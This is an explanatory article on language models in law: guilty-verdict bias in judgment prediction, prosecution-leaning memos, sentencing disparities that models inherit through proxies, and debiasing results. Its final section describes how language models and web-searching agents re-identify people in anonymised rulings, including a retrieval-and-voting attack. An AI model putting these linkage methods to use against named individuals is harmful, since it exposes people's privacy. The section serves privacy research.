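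To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues took real cases from three datasets and had a language model rewrite half of them so that the defendant was innocent. In an illegal logging case, for example, the model could reduce the amount of timber from above the legal threshold of 10 cubic metres to 3. Other rewrites added self-defence or a mental illness. Five annotators checked samples over five rounds. The best existing legal model scored below 0.3 out of 1 on the new test, and training on the invented cases improved predictions considerably.

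Real acquittals were much harder to predict. Jeong and Lee (2026) collected 3,412 South Korean trial court rulings (2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions) for *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They fine-tuned a model on Zhang and colleagues' material. Its false guilty rate was 9.29% on Chinese cases of the kind it had trained on and 82.93% on the Korean cases.

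Jeong and Lee think the model had learned to spot artificial signs of innocence. In one invented case, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, then locks her in so that nobody will hurt her. Real acquittals seldom involve such obvious signs. The Korean fact descriptions are also essentially the prosecutor's charges, even when the court later rejected them. In most of the acquittals, the court found that the offence itself was not established, often for lack of proof, which a reader can hardly tell from a confident description of the crime.

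A bias towards guilty verdicts can't fully explain the 82.93%, because the same model also acquitted 50.12% of the guilty defendants. A model with only that bias would convict most of both groups, but this one convicted innocent people more often than guilty ones. It was trained on Chinese cases and tested on Korean ones, and what it learned may not have carried over.

Jeong and Lee's own system, OBJECTION, adds a defence lawyer. One language model plays both the judge and the lawyer. The judge first considers whether the conduct fits the definition of a crime, then whether something such as self-defence justified it, and then whether the defendant was responsible for it. At each step the judge gives a provisional answer, the lawyer argues against guilt, and the judge decides again. If the defence wins any step, the process ends there with an acquittal.

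In one of the Korean cases, a 76-year-old man who had lost money in a card game came back with a knife, threatened to kill the defendant and stabbed him. Somebody took the knife away, and the defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, calling the police twice. The man died. The judge first found the force excessive because the danger had passed. The lawyer pointed out that the man was still struggling and making threats, and that the defendant had held him only until the police arrived. The judge then accepted self-defence.

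With the defence lawyer, the false guilty rate on the Korean cases was 16.69%. The paper's abstract compares this with the fine-tuned model's 82.93%, but OBJECTION used a general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-7B, without fine-tuning. The fairer comparison is with Qwen going through the same steps without a lawyer. The table shows results with and without the lawyer for three general-purpose models on the Korean cases, and for Qwen on the Chinese cases with invented acquittals.

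| Test and model | False guilty rate, without → with lawyer | Guilty defendants acquitted, without → with lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese cases, Qwen | 53.21% → 10.71% | 3.93% → 33.93% |
| Korean cases, Qwen | 84.49% → 16.69% | 9.99% → 31.29% |
| Korean cases, Gemma | 90.19% → 29.89% | 1.16% → 36.10% |
| Korean cases, Llama | 36.73% → 46.39% | 45.08% → 19.05% |

Qwen found 84.49% of the innocent defendants guilty without being fine-tuned on rulings for this test. Its general training may have included some rulings, but a simpler explanation is that it took the prosecutor's account as fact. A bias toward guilty verdicts can therefore come from the text a model is given as well as the text it was trained on, so adding acquittals to the training set won't necessarily remove it.

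With the defence lawyer, Qwen acquitted about 34 in 100 guilty defendants on the Chinese cases, up from about 4. Whether the lawyer does more good than harm depends on how many defendants are innocent. On the Korean test, where most are, the lawyer prevented about 1,438 wrongful convictions and caused about 275 wrongful acquittals. At those rates, if only 10 of 1,000 defendants were innocent, the lawyer would prevent about 7 wrongful convictions and cause about 211 wrongful acquittals, or roughly 31 for each wrongful conviction prevented.

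Jeong and Lee begin their paper with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In a court where nearly everyone is guilty, their system would wrongly flag thirty guilty people as innocent for every innocent person it identified. They intend it to help lawyers notice overlooked innocence, not to give verdicts, so many false alarms may be tolerable.

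The acquittals are not always well reasoned either. Of Qwen's 404 wrongful acquittals on the Korean cases, 370 came at the first step, and in about 68% of those the model's answer was that the conduct was not a crime, even though its reasoning had concluded that it was. The benefit also varies by model. Llama convicted more innocent people with the lawyer than without. GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, barely changed, from 59.71% to 58.46%. When Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to the model fine-tuned on invented acquittals, it acquitted almost everyone, including 98.93% of the guilty defendants in the Chinese test.

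### Memos that favour prosecution

A similar tilt appears in a task that involves no rulings. Pulvino and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, 20 real American police reports about shoplifting and drug offences, and asked it for memos on whether to prosecute. They also made a second version of each report with a legal flaw, such as an unlawful search or missing evidence. They wrote the requests as if from a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, gave brief or detailed instructions, and varied the suspect's name and race. Changing the name and race made almost no difference. The experiment produced over 140,000 memos.

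Each memo came with a score out of 100, and the researchers treated anything above 50 as favouring charges. The average stayed above 50 in nearly every condition. With detailed instructions from a defence lawyer, minor and moderate flaws lowered the average by only 4 to 6 points, while severe flaws lowered it by 35. Writing as a prosecutor instead of a defence lawyer raised it by about 7 points. In one memo for a defence lawyer, the model predicted that a drug prosecution would go ahead while also stating that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

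Some of the high scores are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem. The unaltered reports describe real arrests, and many of those cases may have been strong enough to charge. The defence version of the request asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score there can be a realistic forecast rather than a recommendation. The weak response to legal flaws is better evidence.

The experiment doesn't show that rulings caused the problem, because it varied the requests and not the training. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a general-purpose model trained on many kinds of text. Pulvino and colleagues suspect that police reports, charging documents, press releases and crime news outweigh the defence's side in the training data. They also mention that developers tune models to please users. Rulings would be at most one cause among several. To isolate their effect, researchers would have to train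 two copies of a model, one with rulings and one without, and give both the same police reports.

### Predicting from evidence and pleadings

The most direct way to fix outcome leakage is to give the model what the parties had before the decision. Liu and colleagues tried this with 657 Chinese civil cases, using each side's list of evidence and the claimant's demands. The models predicted whether the court would grant each demand fully, partly or not at all. Four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 46.72% when given the evidence and 50.46% when given the facts the judge found. When they used the evidence to predict the judge's facts before predicting the outcome, they reached 48.16%, which closed over a third of the gap.

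None of these figures is impressive, since a program that always answered "fully" would score about 39%. Two specialised legal models did worse than that, averaging roughly 30% to 33%.

The models also had trouble weighing conflicting evidence, a part of a judge's work that a facts section leaves out. They were less accurate when the defendant had also submitted evidence, and the order of the evidence affected their predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a complete loss for the claimant in 1.84% of contested cases when the claimant's evidence came last, and in 18.40% when the defendant's did. Claimants actually lost completely in 17.18% of these cases. Newer models may do better, but any system that reads evidence should undergo the same test.

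Liu and colleagues' experiment probably understates how hard it is to work from evidence. They took the evidence lists from published judgments, so the models read the court's summaries of contracts and messages instead of the documents themselves. A judge who has rejected a piece of evidence may describe it differently from the party who submitted it.

Pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out its case, avoid this problem because the parties write them before the outcome exists. In the Employment Tribunal, these are the worker's claim form and the employer's response, but researchers can rarely get them. Medvedeva and colleagues obtained documents written before the judgment in European Court of Human Rights cases, and reported in 2021 that their models performed worse with these than with text from the judgments. Watson and colleagues caution that part of the drop may reflect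 missing information as well as the removal of leakage. Even so, the lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants a forecast before the hearing, because they will be missing the same information.

The selection problem would remain even if courts released the pleadings in every case, because the cases that settled would have no ruling to serve as the right answer. Researchers could train models on settlement amounts instead, but those are often confidential and reflect the parties' bargaining power as well as the law.

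Another option is to choose a task for which the documents are complete. Kapoor and colleagues point to the US Social Security Administration, which uses software to find mistakes in benefits decisions. One such mistake is refusing a claim without addressing a medical problem the claimant raised. The software needs only the claim and the decision to find it.

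## Sentencing disparities and model bias

A sentencing disparity is a difference between the sentences that two groups of defendants receive. Suppose courts in one region give men convicted of theft 14 months on average and women 10. Part of this four-month disparity may be justified, because the men may have stolen more or had longer criminal records. If men and women with similar thefts and records still get 13 and 11 months on average, the remaining two months are an unwarranted disparity, meaning one that no legally relevant difference between the cases explains.

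*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) separately measures three ways a model can treat defendants unfairly. A model is inconsistent if its answer changes when a legally irrelevant detail changes. It is biased if those changes systematically favour one group. It has unequal accuracy if its errors are larger for one group than for another.

The table applies these definitions to four imaginary models. Each predicts the sentence in two theft cases, first with a man as the defendant and then with a woman. The court gave 14 months in both cases.

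| Model | Months for a man | Months for a woman | Average, man / woman | Average error, man / woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 16 | 16, 12 | 14 / 14 | 2 / 2 |
| B | 16, 16 | 12, 12 | 16 / 12 | 2 / 2 |
| C | 14, 14 | 10, 18 | 14 / 14 | 0 / 4 |
| D | 14, 14 | 10, 10 | 14 / 10 | 0 / 4 |

All four models are inconsistent. This is Model A's only fault, but it still means a defendant can get 16 months instead of 12. Model B's sentences are two months too long for men and two months too short for women. This favours women by four months, but a developer who checked only the size of the errors would miss it. Model C favours neither sex, but its predictions are perfect for men and unreliable for women. Model D is both biased and less accurate for women.

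### Disparities among human judges

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023), which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, found that Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than White men in federal courts between fiscal years 2017 and 2021, and Hispanic men received sentences 11.2% longer than White men. Women's sentences were 29.2% shorter than men's.

Most of the racial gap came from the decision whether to imprison someone. Black men were 23.4% less likely than White men to get probation. Among defendants who went to prison, who make up 94% of cases, the gap fell to 4.7% for Black men and 1.9% for Hispanic men. Hispanic women's sentences were 27.8% longer than White women's across all cases, but 5.9% shorter when the Commission counted only prison terms.

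If a developer trains a model only on prison terms, the data will contain a sentencing gap of about 5% between Black and White men. Including probation raises the gap to about 13%. The model trained only on prison terms might look fairer, although both models would be trained on sentences from the same courts.

The gap in prison terms was also widest for short sentences. Black men's terms were 6.8% longer among sentences of 18 months or less, 1.3% longer among those between 18 months and five years, and about 1% shorter among those longer than five years.

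The unwarranted part of a sentencing disparity is hard to measure. *Federal Criminal Sentencing*, a RAND study of over half a million federal cases from 2006 to 2020, found that Black defendants' sentences were about 19 months longer on average. Demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months.

These figures don't show that the 17 months are fair and the other two are unfair. A rule that adds time for previous convictions applies to everyone, but it adds more for a group that the police arrest more often. The RAND study presents the 17 months as evidence of the system's disparate impact. Sentencing statistics can't determine whether the rule is justified.

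Judges also differ from one another. TRAC, a research organisation that analyses federal records, compared judges in the same courthouse. In half of the 159 courthouses, their median prison terms differed by 16 months or more, and in five by more than 60 months. Judges agreed perfectly in only seven. Special circumstances may account for some of this. In an earlier comparison of judges in the same city, the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that such differences had been growing, though more slowly after 2011.

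The rules have changed since these studies. For years the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines instructed federal judges to disregard factors such as a traumatic upbringing in most cases, but the Commission removed that guidance in 2025, according to *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing* (2026). A model trained on older rulings would have learned the older practice.

### How a model learns a disparity

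A model learns to predict sentences by reducing its error on past ones. Let *f*(*x*) be the sentence that the legally relevant facts *x* would lead to, and let *g* be 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. If courts add δ months for that group, the prediction with the lowest average error is

$$\hat{S} = f(x) + \delta g$$

If courts have given one group longer sentences than others for similar crimes, a model trained on their rulings predicts sentences most accurately by adding the same extra months. Rewarding the model for matching the recorded sentence also encourages this. Unlike a bias toward guilty verdicts, which can affect any defendant, this fault harms the group that received the longer sentences.

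An obvious remedy is to delete *g*, so that the model never sees a defendant's race or sex. This works poorly if the text contains a proxy, which is a detail that tends to go with membership of the group. With a proxy *z* in the text, the best prediction becomes

$$\hat{S} = f(x) + \delta\, P(g=1 \mid x, z)$$

The model now adds the extra months in proportion to how likely the defendant is to belong to the group.

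Suppose a city's courts give members of a minority two extra months for the same offence. The city's east and west sides have equal numbers of defendants, and the minority makes up 90% of those from the east and 10% of those from the west. If a developer removes ethnicity from the training data but leaves the addresses in, the model adds 1.8 months for everyone from the east and 0.2 for everyone from the west.

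After the deletion, minority defendants get an average of 1.64 extra months and other defendants get 0.36. The gap shrinks from 2 months to 1.28, a reduction of only about a third. The deletion also creates a new injustice, because a majority defendant from the east side now gets 1.8 extra months that no court would have imposed.

Rulings are full of possible proxies for group membership, such as first names, schools and jobs. In China, another is household registration (*hukou*), which officially classes people as rural or urban. Deleting every such detail would damage the case description. If a defendant is a nurse, the job may hint at the defendant's sex, but it also explains how the defendant had access to morphine. Deleting group membership from every record also makes it harder to check whether the model treats the groups differently.

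A model can also be worse at predicting one group's cases. *FairLex* (2022) measured how well models trained on rulings from several courts performed for each group. On European Court of Human Rights cases, scores differed by 16.2 percentage points between groups defined by the applicant's gender, and by 21.5 points between two groups of defendant states.

### LLMs on Trial

Hu and colleagues tested 16 language models on Chinese criminal cases. They started from an existing collection of rulings in which legal experts had marked details such as the defendant's sex and education, along with the sentence that mentions each one. They chose 65 features that should not affect the punishment, with 161 possible values in total. For each value, they rewrote the relevant sentences in 1,100 rulings, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts.

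Some features describe the crime or the people involved, and others describe the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcasts the trial. The study excludes cases in which a feature is legally relevant. For example, a defendant's occupation can be relevant to a charge of accepting bribes.

The researchers instructed each model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to give its sentence in a fixed format. They submitted each version of a case as a separate query so the model could not compare versions. In the main test, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero.

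To measure bias, they fitted an equation for each feature:

$$\ln(S+1) = \gamma + \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathrm{Treated}_j + \sum_i \beta_i\,\mathrm{ID}_i + \varepsilon$$

*S* is the model's sentence in months. The ID terms give each ruling its own baseline, so the equation compares versions of the same case rather than serious crimes with minor ones. Treated indicates the changed value, such as "female" when the reference value is "male", and its coefficient α is the estimated effect of the change.

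The equation uses logarithms because a few prison sentences are very long. A coefficient of 0.05 multiplies *S* + 1 by about 1.051, so a sentence of 36 months becomes 37 × 1.051 − 1, or about 37.9 months, which is 1.9 months longer. The same coefficient would add about three weeks to the nurse's 14-month sentence.

Setting aside one reference value for each feature leaves 96 effects to test. Even if none of them were real, about five would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by luck. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that chance alone would produce as many significant effects as they found. It was very low for 14 of the 15 models tested at temperature zero. The calculation assumes that the 96 tests are independent, but they aren't quite, because values of the same feature share a reference value. This assumption probably makes the evidence look somewhat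 stronger than it is, though the researchers' other checks agreed with the main result.

Changing a feature changed the models' answers in roughly one ruling in six. Fourteen of the 15 models also had unequal accuracy. Demographic features had more significant effects than other features, and the defendant's wealth was among the most influential. Newer and larger models were no less biased, and neither Chinese nor American models had a consistent advantage.

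The level of the court was also among the features with the most bias. Higher courts handle more serious crimes, so a model that predicts a longer sentence when it sees a higher court may be using a real pattern in rulings. This can help it predict sentences from incomplete information. But if the model acts as the judge, two people who did the same thing get different punishments because different courts tried them.

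All of these models predicted sentences poorly. Their average error was 64.9 months (more than five years), and their average percentage error was 219%. A prediction that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so an average this high must come largely from predictions that were far too long. The fine-tuned model and the newer general models discussed earlier had errors of about 21% to 24% on a different set of Chinese cases, so they may not share the older models' biases.

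Hu and colleagues found that more accurate models were also more biased. They suggest that a model that learns the patterns in real judicial data also learns the courts' biases. This is plausible, but the more accurate models may have seemed more biased just because their answers were more consistent. The study counted how many features had a significant effect, and such effects are easier to detect when a model's answers vary less at random. Less consistent models had fewer detectable biases, and raising the temperature reduced the number further.

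### Whether rulings caused the bias

The models' biases often resembled those of human courts. Women generally got shorter sentences when the defendant's sex made a difference, and people registered as rural tended to get longer ones when household registration did. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions.

But Hu and colleagues tested general-purpose models, which developers train on many kinds of text. News reports, novels and academic papers about sentencing describe the same patterns. Some of the biases also concerned traits that Chinese rulings rarely record, such as sexual orientation, so the models can't have learned much about those from rulings. Hu and colleagues accept that judicial records may not be the only source of the biases.

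Other experiments with general-purpose models are even harder to explain as bias inherited from courts. In *Bias or Justice?*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) gave three models a Polish indictment for stealing a smartphone from a shop and varied the defendant's details. Differences in sentence length between men and women were not statistically significant. Gemma, a small model from Google, gave average sentences of 4.5 months to women born in Warsaw and 2.4 months to women born in the Middle East or Africa.

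The research that Struniawski and colleagues cite found harsher treatment of minorities, so Gemma's leniency does not fit their claim that the models replicate real inequalities. The paper's birthplace results for the other two models are nearly identical, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored. Answers to the same indictment also varied widely within one model, with Mixtral's sentences for men ranging from 0 to 40 months.

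In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated a mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models were more consistent than human jurors but biased against White defendants, the opposite of what one would expect from American sentencing records. When Pulvino's team swapped suspects' names and races in the police reports, the memos hardly changed.

Later training can also create bias. In an experiment described in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), researchers first fine-tuned a model on 10,000 prompts that never referred to people. They then used reinforcement learning that involved no court rulings and rewarded only helpfulness, and the model's answers came to depend more on race and gender.

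### Models trained on court documents

In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of a model trained on court documents. They used 10,000 Hindi-language bail cases from the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, and the court had refused bail in 64% of them. They reduced each case to five keywords and two categories of crime, then trained a decision tree, a simple model that reaches its answer through a series of checks on these inputs.

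The researchers replaced any Hindu or Muslim name among the keywords with a name from the other community. The predicted probability that the court would refuse bail differed by 0.237 overall. The difference was largest for theft (0.48), followed by dowry cases (0.38), and small for murder (0.071) and drugs (0.054).

The bias didn't always favour the same religious group. In murder cases where the model had predicted that bail would be refused, switching to a Hindu name changed the prediction to bail more often than switching to a Muslim name did. In dowry cases where it had predicted bail, switching to a Hindu name more often changed the prediction to a refusal.

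The experiment shows that a model trained on court documents can give weight to a name. The size of the effect is weak evidence about language models, because the decision tree had only seven inputs, so swapping the name changed a large part of the information it could use. Girhepuje and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show bias among Indian judges. Hindus are the majority in Uttar Pradesh, so the model may have had more Hindu cases to learn from.

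Later Indian work uses language models. *IBPS* (2025) presents one fine-tuned on 150,430 High Court bail judgments, with annotations such as age, health and criminal history. Its abstract describes tests with and without access to statutes but no comparison between religious groups or castes. This omission is worrying because the model learned to predict bail decisions, which the abstract says suffer from subjectivity and inconsistency.

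In *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2025) looked for social bias by searching the Swiss corpus for translations of 70 terms that experts consider undesirable ways to describe people. They instead found that the French word for "victim" was associated with dismissed appeals. Courts had dismissed 76.2% of the appeals in the training data, but 79.7% of the word's occurrences came from dismissed ones. A model fine-tuned on the corpus treated "victim" as a sign of dismissal, even in some appeals that had succeeded.

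Wehnert and colleagues conclude that these associations are accidents of language, since "victim" is a neutral word in a ruling. Their method may have been too crude to find social bias, because judges seldom use insulting terms and a translated word can have a harmless meaning. The German word for "housewife" was associated with successful appeals and the Italian word with dismissals, a difference that is hard to explain by attitudes towards housewives.

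The best hint that models inherit differences between courts comes from China. *Equality before the Law* (2021) trained separate prediction models on rulings from different groups, for example one model per region to stand in for that region's judges, and measured how often the models disagreed. Models trained on different regions disagreed much more than models trained on men's and women's cases. However, the regions may also have had different kinds of crime, which could affect what each model learned.

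A cleaner experiment would use three copies of one base model. Researchers would train the first on rulings and the second on the same amount of other legal text, such as statutes and textbooks, and leave the third alone. After identical fine-tuning, all three would answer the same counterfactual cases. If only the first copy gave harsher sentences to one group, the rulings would be the likely cause. Training a fourth copy on the same rulings, with the recorded sentences adjusted to remove a known disparity, would show whether the bias came from that disparity or from something else about how judges write.

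Stammbach and Henderson released the versions of ModernBERT they had trained on 8.3 million American opinions, and the original model is also public. They say they did not investigate bias. Another team could fine-tune the original and the further-trained versions to predict sentences and compare the results, though published American opinions come mostly from appeals and would be a limited source of sentencing data.

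### Models and the average judge

In some recent studies, models appear to do better than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (*Justice Quarterly*, 2026) compares how versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude and 123 retired judges sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves were.

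The pilot study *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) found that models' sentences correlated strongly with those of real courts and were about as severe. Models may also ignore some factors that should not affect a ruling. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had previously given to 31 federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's answers, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not.

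If a defendant's sentence depends on which judge is free that day, a more consistent model would remove one kind of unfairness. The *Justice Quarterly* paper goes further and argues that models close to the average are closer to any plausible correct sentence, even though nobody knows what that sentence is.

There is some mathematics behind this argument. If *n* judges give sentences *S*<sub>1</sub> to *S*<sub>n</sub> with the average *S̄*, then for any correct sentence *T*

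$$|\bar{S} - T| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |S_i - T|$$

A model that predicts the average of several judges' sentences is never further from the correct sentence than the judges are on average. Suppose three judges give 12, 14 and 19 months, an average of 15. If 14 months is correct, the judges are off by an average of 2.3 months, while the model is off by 1.

If 10 months is correct, however, the judges are off by 5 months on average, and so is the model. Averaging removes the errors that judges make in different directions, but not the ones they share, such as a bias against one group that most judges have.

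If judges give men 14 months on average and women 10 for the same crime, a model that predicts those averages exactly also reproduces the entire gap. It may also spread the gap further, because a whole court system might use the same model, while a biased judge affects only that judge's cases.

*Identifying biases in legal data* (2021) compares a model trained to represent a "typical" judge with a "fair" judge who satisfies one of three definitions of fairness, and finds measurable differences between them. Researchers could test a language model in a similar way by giving it and human judges the same fictional cases, changing only the defendant's race or sex, and comparing the gaps between versions as well as the averages.

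### What it costs to reduce bias

Developers usually measure the downside of reducing bias as lost accuracy, which can mislead when accuracy means matching past rulings. If courts give men 14 months and women 10 for the same theft, a model that gives everyone 12 is scored as wrong by two months every time, while a model that reproduces the disparity is scored as perfect. Lower accuracy may therefore mean that the correction worked. However, it does make a model less useful if the model's only purpose is to forecast what a court will do.

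One technique, adversarial learning, trains a second model to predict the defendant's group from the first model's internal calculations, and adjusts the first model until those predictions fail. *Equality before the Law* reports that this and similar methods effectively reduced the influence of biased data. In principle, the technique also reduces the influence of proxies, because the second model can use information from an address as well as from a stated ethnicity.

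Fine-tuning on suitable examples is another option. In *InSaAF*, a follow-up by the group behind the bail study, Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 74,000 short legal questions in which only the person's identity varied. One asks whether the murder statute applies to Prabodh, a Marathi man who has planted a tree in a garden. Their fairness score is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer for every identity.

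A model that always answers "no" would get a perfect fairness score, and it would be right about 93% of the time on these questions. Tripathi and colleagues therefore combine the fairness score with F1, the measure that balances precision and recall:

$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{RFS} \times F_1}{\mathrm{RFS} + F_1}$$

The legal safety score (LSS) combines the fairness score (RFS) with F1. A model that always answers "no" finds none of the cases where the law applies, so its F1 and LSS are both zero. Fine-tuning improved the LSS of two LLaMA models. But the questions are much simpler than a real case, and a model that correctly answers that planting a tree isn't murder may still give unequal sentences to people who have committed murder.

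A more recent attempt to weaken stereotypes in a legal model failed and had a side effect. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) fine-tuned LegalBERT, a small model pretrained on legal text. They trained it on European Court of Human Rights cases to predict which articles of the Convention an applicant says the state has violated. During training they added a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes, which psychologists often describe in terms of how warm and how competent a group seems. The penalty pushed apart the model's representations of words at opposite ends of these two scales.

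| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap in predictions, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap in predictions, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Gap in error rates, ethnicity | 0.185 | 0.203 |
| Error of the explanations | 0.128 | 0.170 |

The small changes in F1 and in the gaps are within the variation between training runs. The last row shows a clearer change, in explanations that list the words that mattered most to a prediction. The researchers kept only the top 5% of words, hid the rest, and measured how far the predicted probability moved. It moved further after the intervention in all five training runs, so the explanations had become less reliable. A penalty built from randomly paired words had the same effect, so the cause was probably this general kind of penalty and not the psychology behind it.

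The gaps are hard to interpret. El Kacemi and colleagues sorted cases by keywords, and 931 of the 1,000 test cases contained a gender keyword, so the "gender" rows don't compare women with men. Applicants from ethnic minorities may also complain about different things, in which case a fair model should give different predictions for them. Even so, a lawyer who noticed that the model's explanations had changed might have wrongly assumed that its fairness had changed too.

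A direct approach worked better in the study that found helpfulness training amplifying bias. Training also rewarded the models for giving the same answer when only race or gender changed, and they stayed less biased throughout training than the one rewarded for helpfulness alone. The training pairs covered only Black and White people and men and women, so a developer of an Indian bail model would have to write new pairs for religion and caste.

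## Identifying people in anonymised rulings

Details such as a job or an address, which can act as proxies in a sentencing model, can also reveal who the defendant is. Many courts remove names before publishing a ruling, but much of the other information has to stay for the ruling to make sense.

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name or a phone number, points to one person by itself, while a quasi-identifier, such as someone's sex or a description of their appearance, does so only in combination with others. Sex, date of birth and postal code together are enough to single out between 63% and 87% of the US population, according to research cited in the paper.

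Suppose the court publishes the nurse's ruling without his name, but leaves in his town, job, sex and age.

| Detail in the ruling | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| lives in the town | 6,000 |
| works as a nurse | 40 |
| is a man | 5 |
| is in his thirties | 1 |

In information theory, a detail that halves the group is worth one bit. Picking one person out of 6,000 takes about 12.55 bits, and the three details after the town supply them:

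$$\log_2\frac{6000}{40} + \log_2\frac{40}{5} + \log_2\frac{5}{1} \approx 7.23 + 3.00 + 2.32 = 12.55$$

The nurse's job narrows the search more than his sex and age combined. It is also the hardest detail for the court to remove, because the theft makes little sense without it. Removing the town would be easier. If the ruling mentioned only a region of 600,000 people with the same mix of residents, 100 men would fit the description. But a single local news report about a nurse and missing morphine could bring that number back down to one.

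A language model can arrive at the nurse's name by three routes:

- **Memorisation:** the model's training data included the name, in an unmasked copy of the ruling or in a news report, and the model can reproduce it.
- **Inference:** the model combines clues in the text with general knowledge. A reference to a local festival might reveal the town, for example, even if the court blanked it out.
- **Linkage:** the model works as an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as web search, and matches the ruling to public sources such as the news report and the hospital's staff page.

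Training on rulings can add to what a model has memorised, but linkage doesn't depend on memorisation, since an agent can read a ruling that was never in any training data. Leaving the nurse's ruling out of a training set therefore protects him from memorisation but not from an agent that finds the ruling online.

### Tests on court rulings

In the largest test on real rulings, *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), language models tried to guess the names of people in 7,673 anonymised rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Only the court knew the real names, so it checked the plausible guesses. The models identified only one person, and those that succeeded were small models trained on legal text.

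Nyffenegger and colleagues tried GPT-4 on just 50 of the most promising rulings, and it kept replying that the person was not in the text. They suggest that this may reflect OpenAI's privacy training, so it is weak evidence that the model couldn't identify the people. When they gave GPT-4 Wikipedia biographies with the names removed, it got at least part of the name right for 71% of people, though most people who end up in court don't have a Wikipedia page.

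The researchers then tested whether models could identify people when given news coverage of their cases. They matched seven rulings to newspaper coverage by hand, collected roughly 100 articles on each case, and added 1,000 unrelated articles. Without the articles, no model identified anyone. When a retrieval program supplied the five most relevant passages, GPT-3.5 identified four of the seven people and GPT-4 identified five, although each produced a full name only once. Both models missed the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify.

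The experiment used only seven cases, which the researchers chose because they already knew that a match was possible. They also found some of the articles by searching for the person's name, which somebody who doesn't know the name can't do. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can identify the person once somebody has found the relevant articles. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited the study for the view that the current risk is low for well-anonymised Swiss rulings. That view is based on tests of models from 2023 that could not search the web.

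People who could search the web did much better. In *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023) gave 54 law students a total of 50 German rulings, with up to 35 minutes for each attempt. The rulings contained 484 masked items, such as names, towns, dates and web addresses. The students gave confident answers for 184 of them, and the researchers confirmed 120, about a quarter of all the masked items. The average attempt took 33 minutes and cost about €7 in pay.

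The students relied most on news sites and on the web pages of the people and organisations involved. Courts also revealed identifying details by leaving one mention of a name unmasked, or by masking a detail that another court had left visible in its ruling on the same dispute. Often the remaining facts were too specific. If a ruling includes the fact that an athlete came fifth at a particular tournament, for example, anyone can look up the name.

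The figure of a quarter covers all masked items, and the share for people's names was lower. By a rough calculation from the shares that Deuber and colleagues report, a student who received a ruling recovered about 8% of the masked names of individuals and about 20% of the masked towns. A town can still help identify someone, as the nurse's case shows. Having more students work on the same ruling also helped. One student found on average 45% of the items that anyone confirmed for a ruling, and four students found 95%.

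These rates may not hold for German rulings in general. The researchers chose rulings that used a wide range of masking techniques, including real initials, which turned out to be especially weak. They left out federal courts because those cases attract more press coverage. They also had no access to the original rulings, so they could confirm an answer only if public evidence supported it.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, automated the attack and knew what the masked text said. They used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had masked the identifying details by hand. For each blank, a program retrieves relevant passages from a library of background documents, and a small language model with 4 billion parameters guesses the missing text. The program inserts each guess into the judgment,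 where it may help with the next blank, and continues until none are left.

An early mistake can spoil later answers, so the researchers filled in the blanks in several different orders and combined the results by weighted voting. The score of a candidate answer *c* is

$$A(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(c_i = c)\, p_i$$

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the answer from run *i*, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave it, and 𝟙 is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If two runs on the nurse's ruling name town A with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and one run names town B with 0.6, town A wins by 0.7 to 0.6.

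Charpentier and Lison tested two libraries. The general one held court summaries, legal reports and notices of pending cases, along with articles and blog posts that another language model wrote about the cases. The other held the original, unmasked judgments. The table shows how often the combined answer matched the original exactly.

| Library | Model | Direct identifiers | Quasi-identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
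| general | without reasoning | 6.9% | 15.2% |
| general | with reasoning | 6.6% | 16.2% |
| originals | without reasoning | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| originals | with reasoning | 81.5% | 55.2% |

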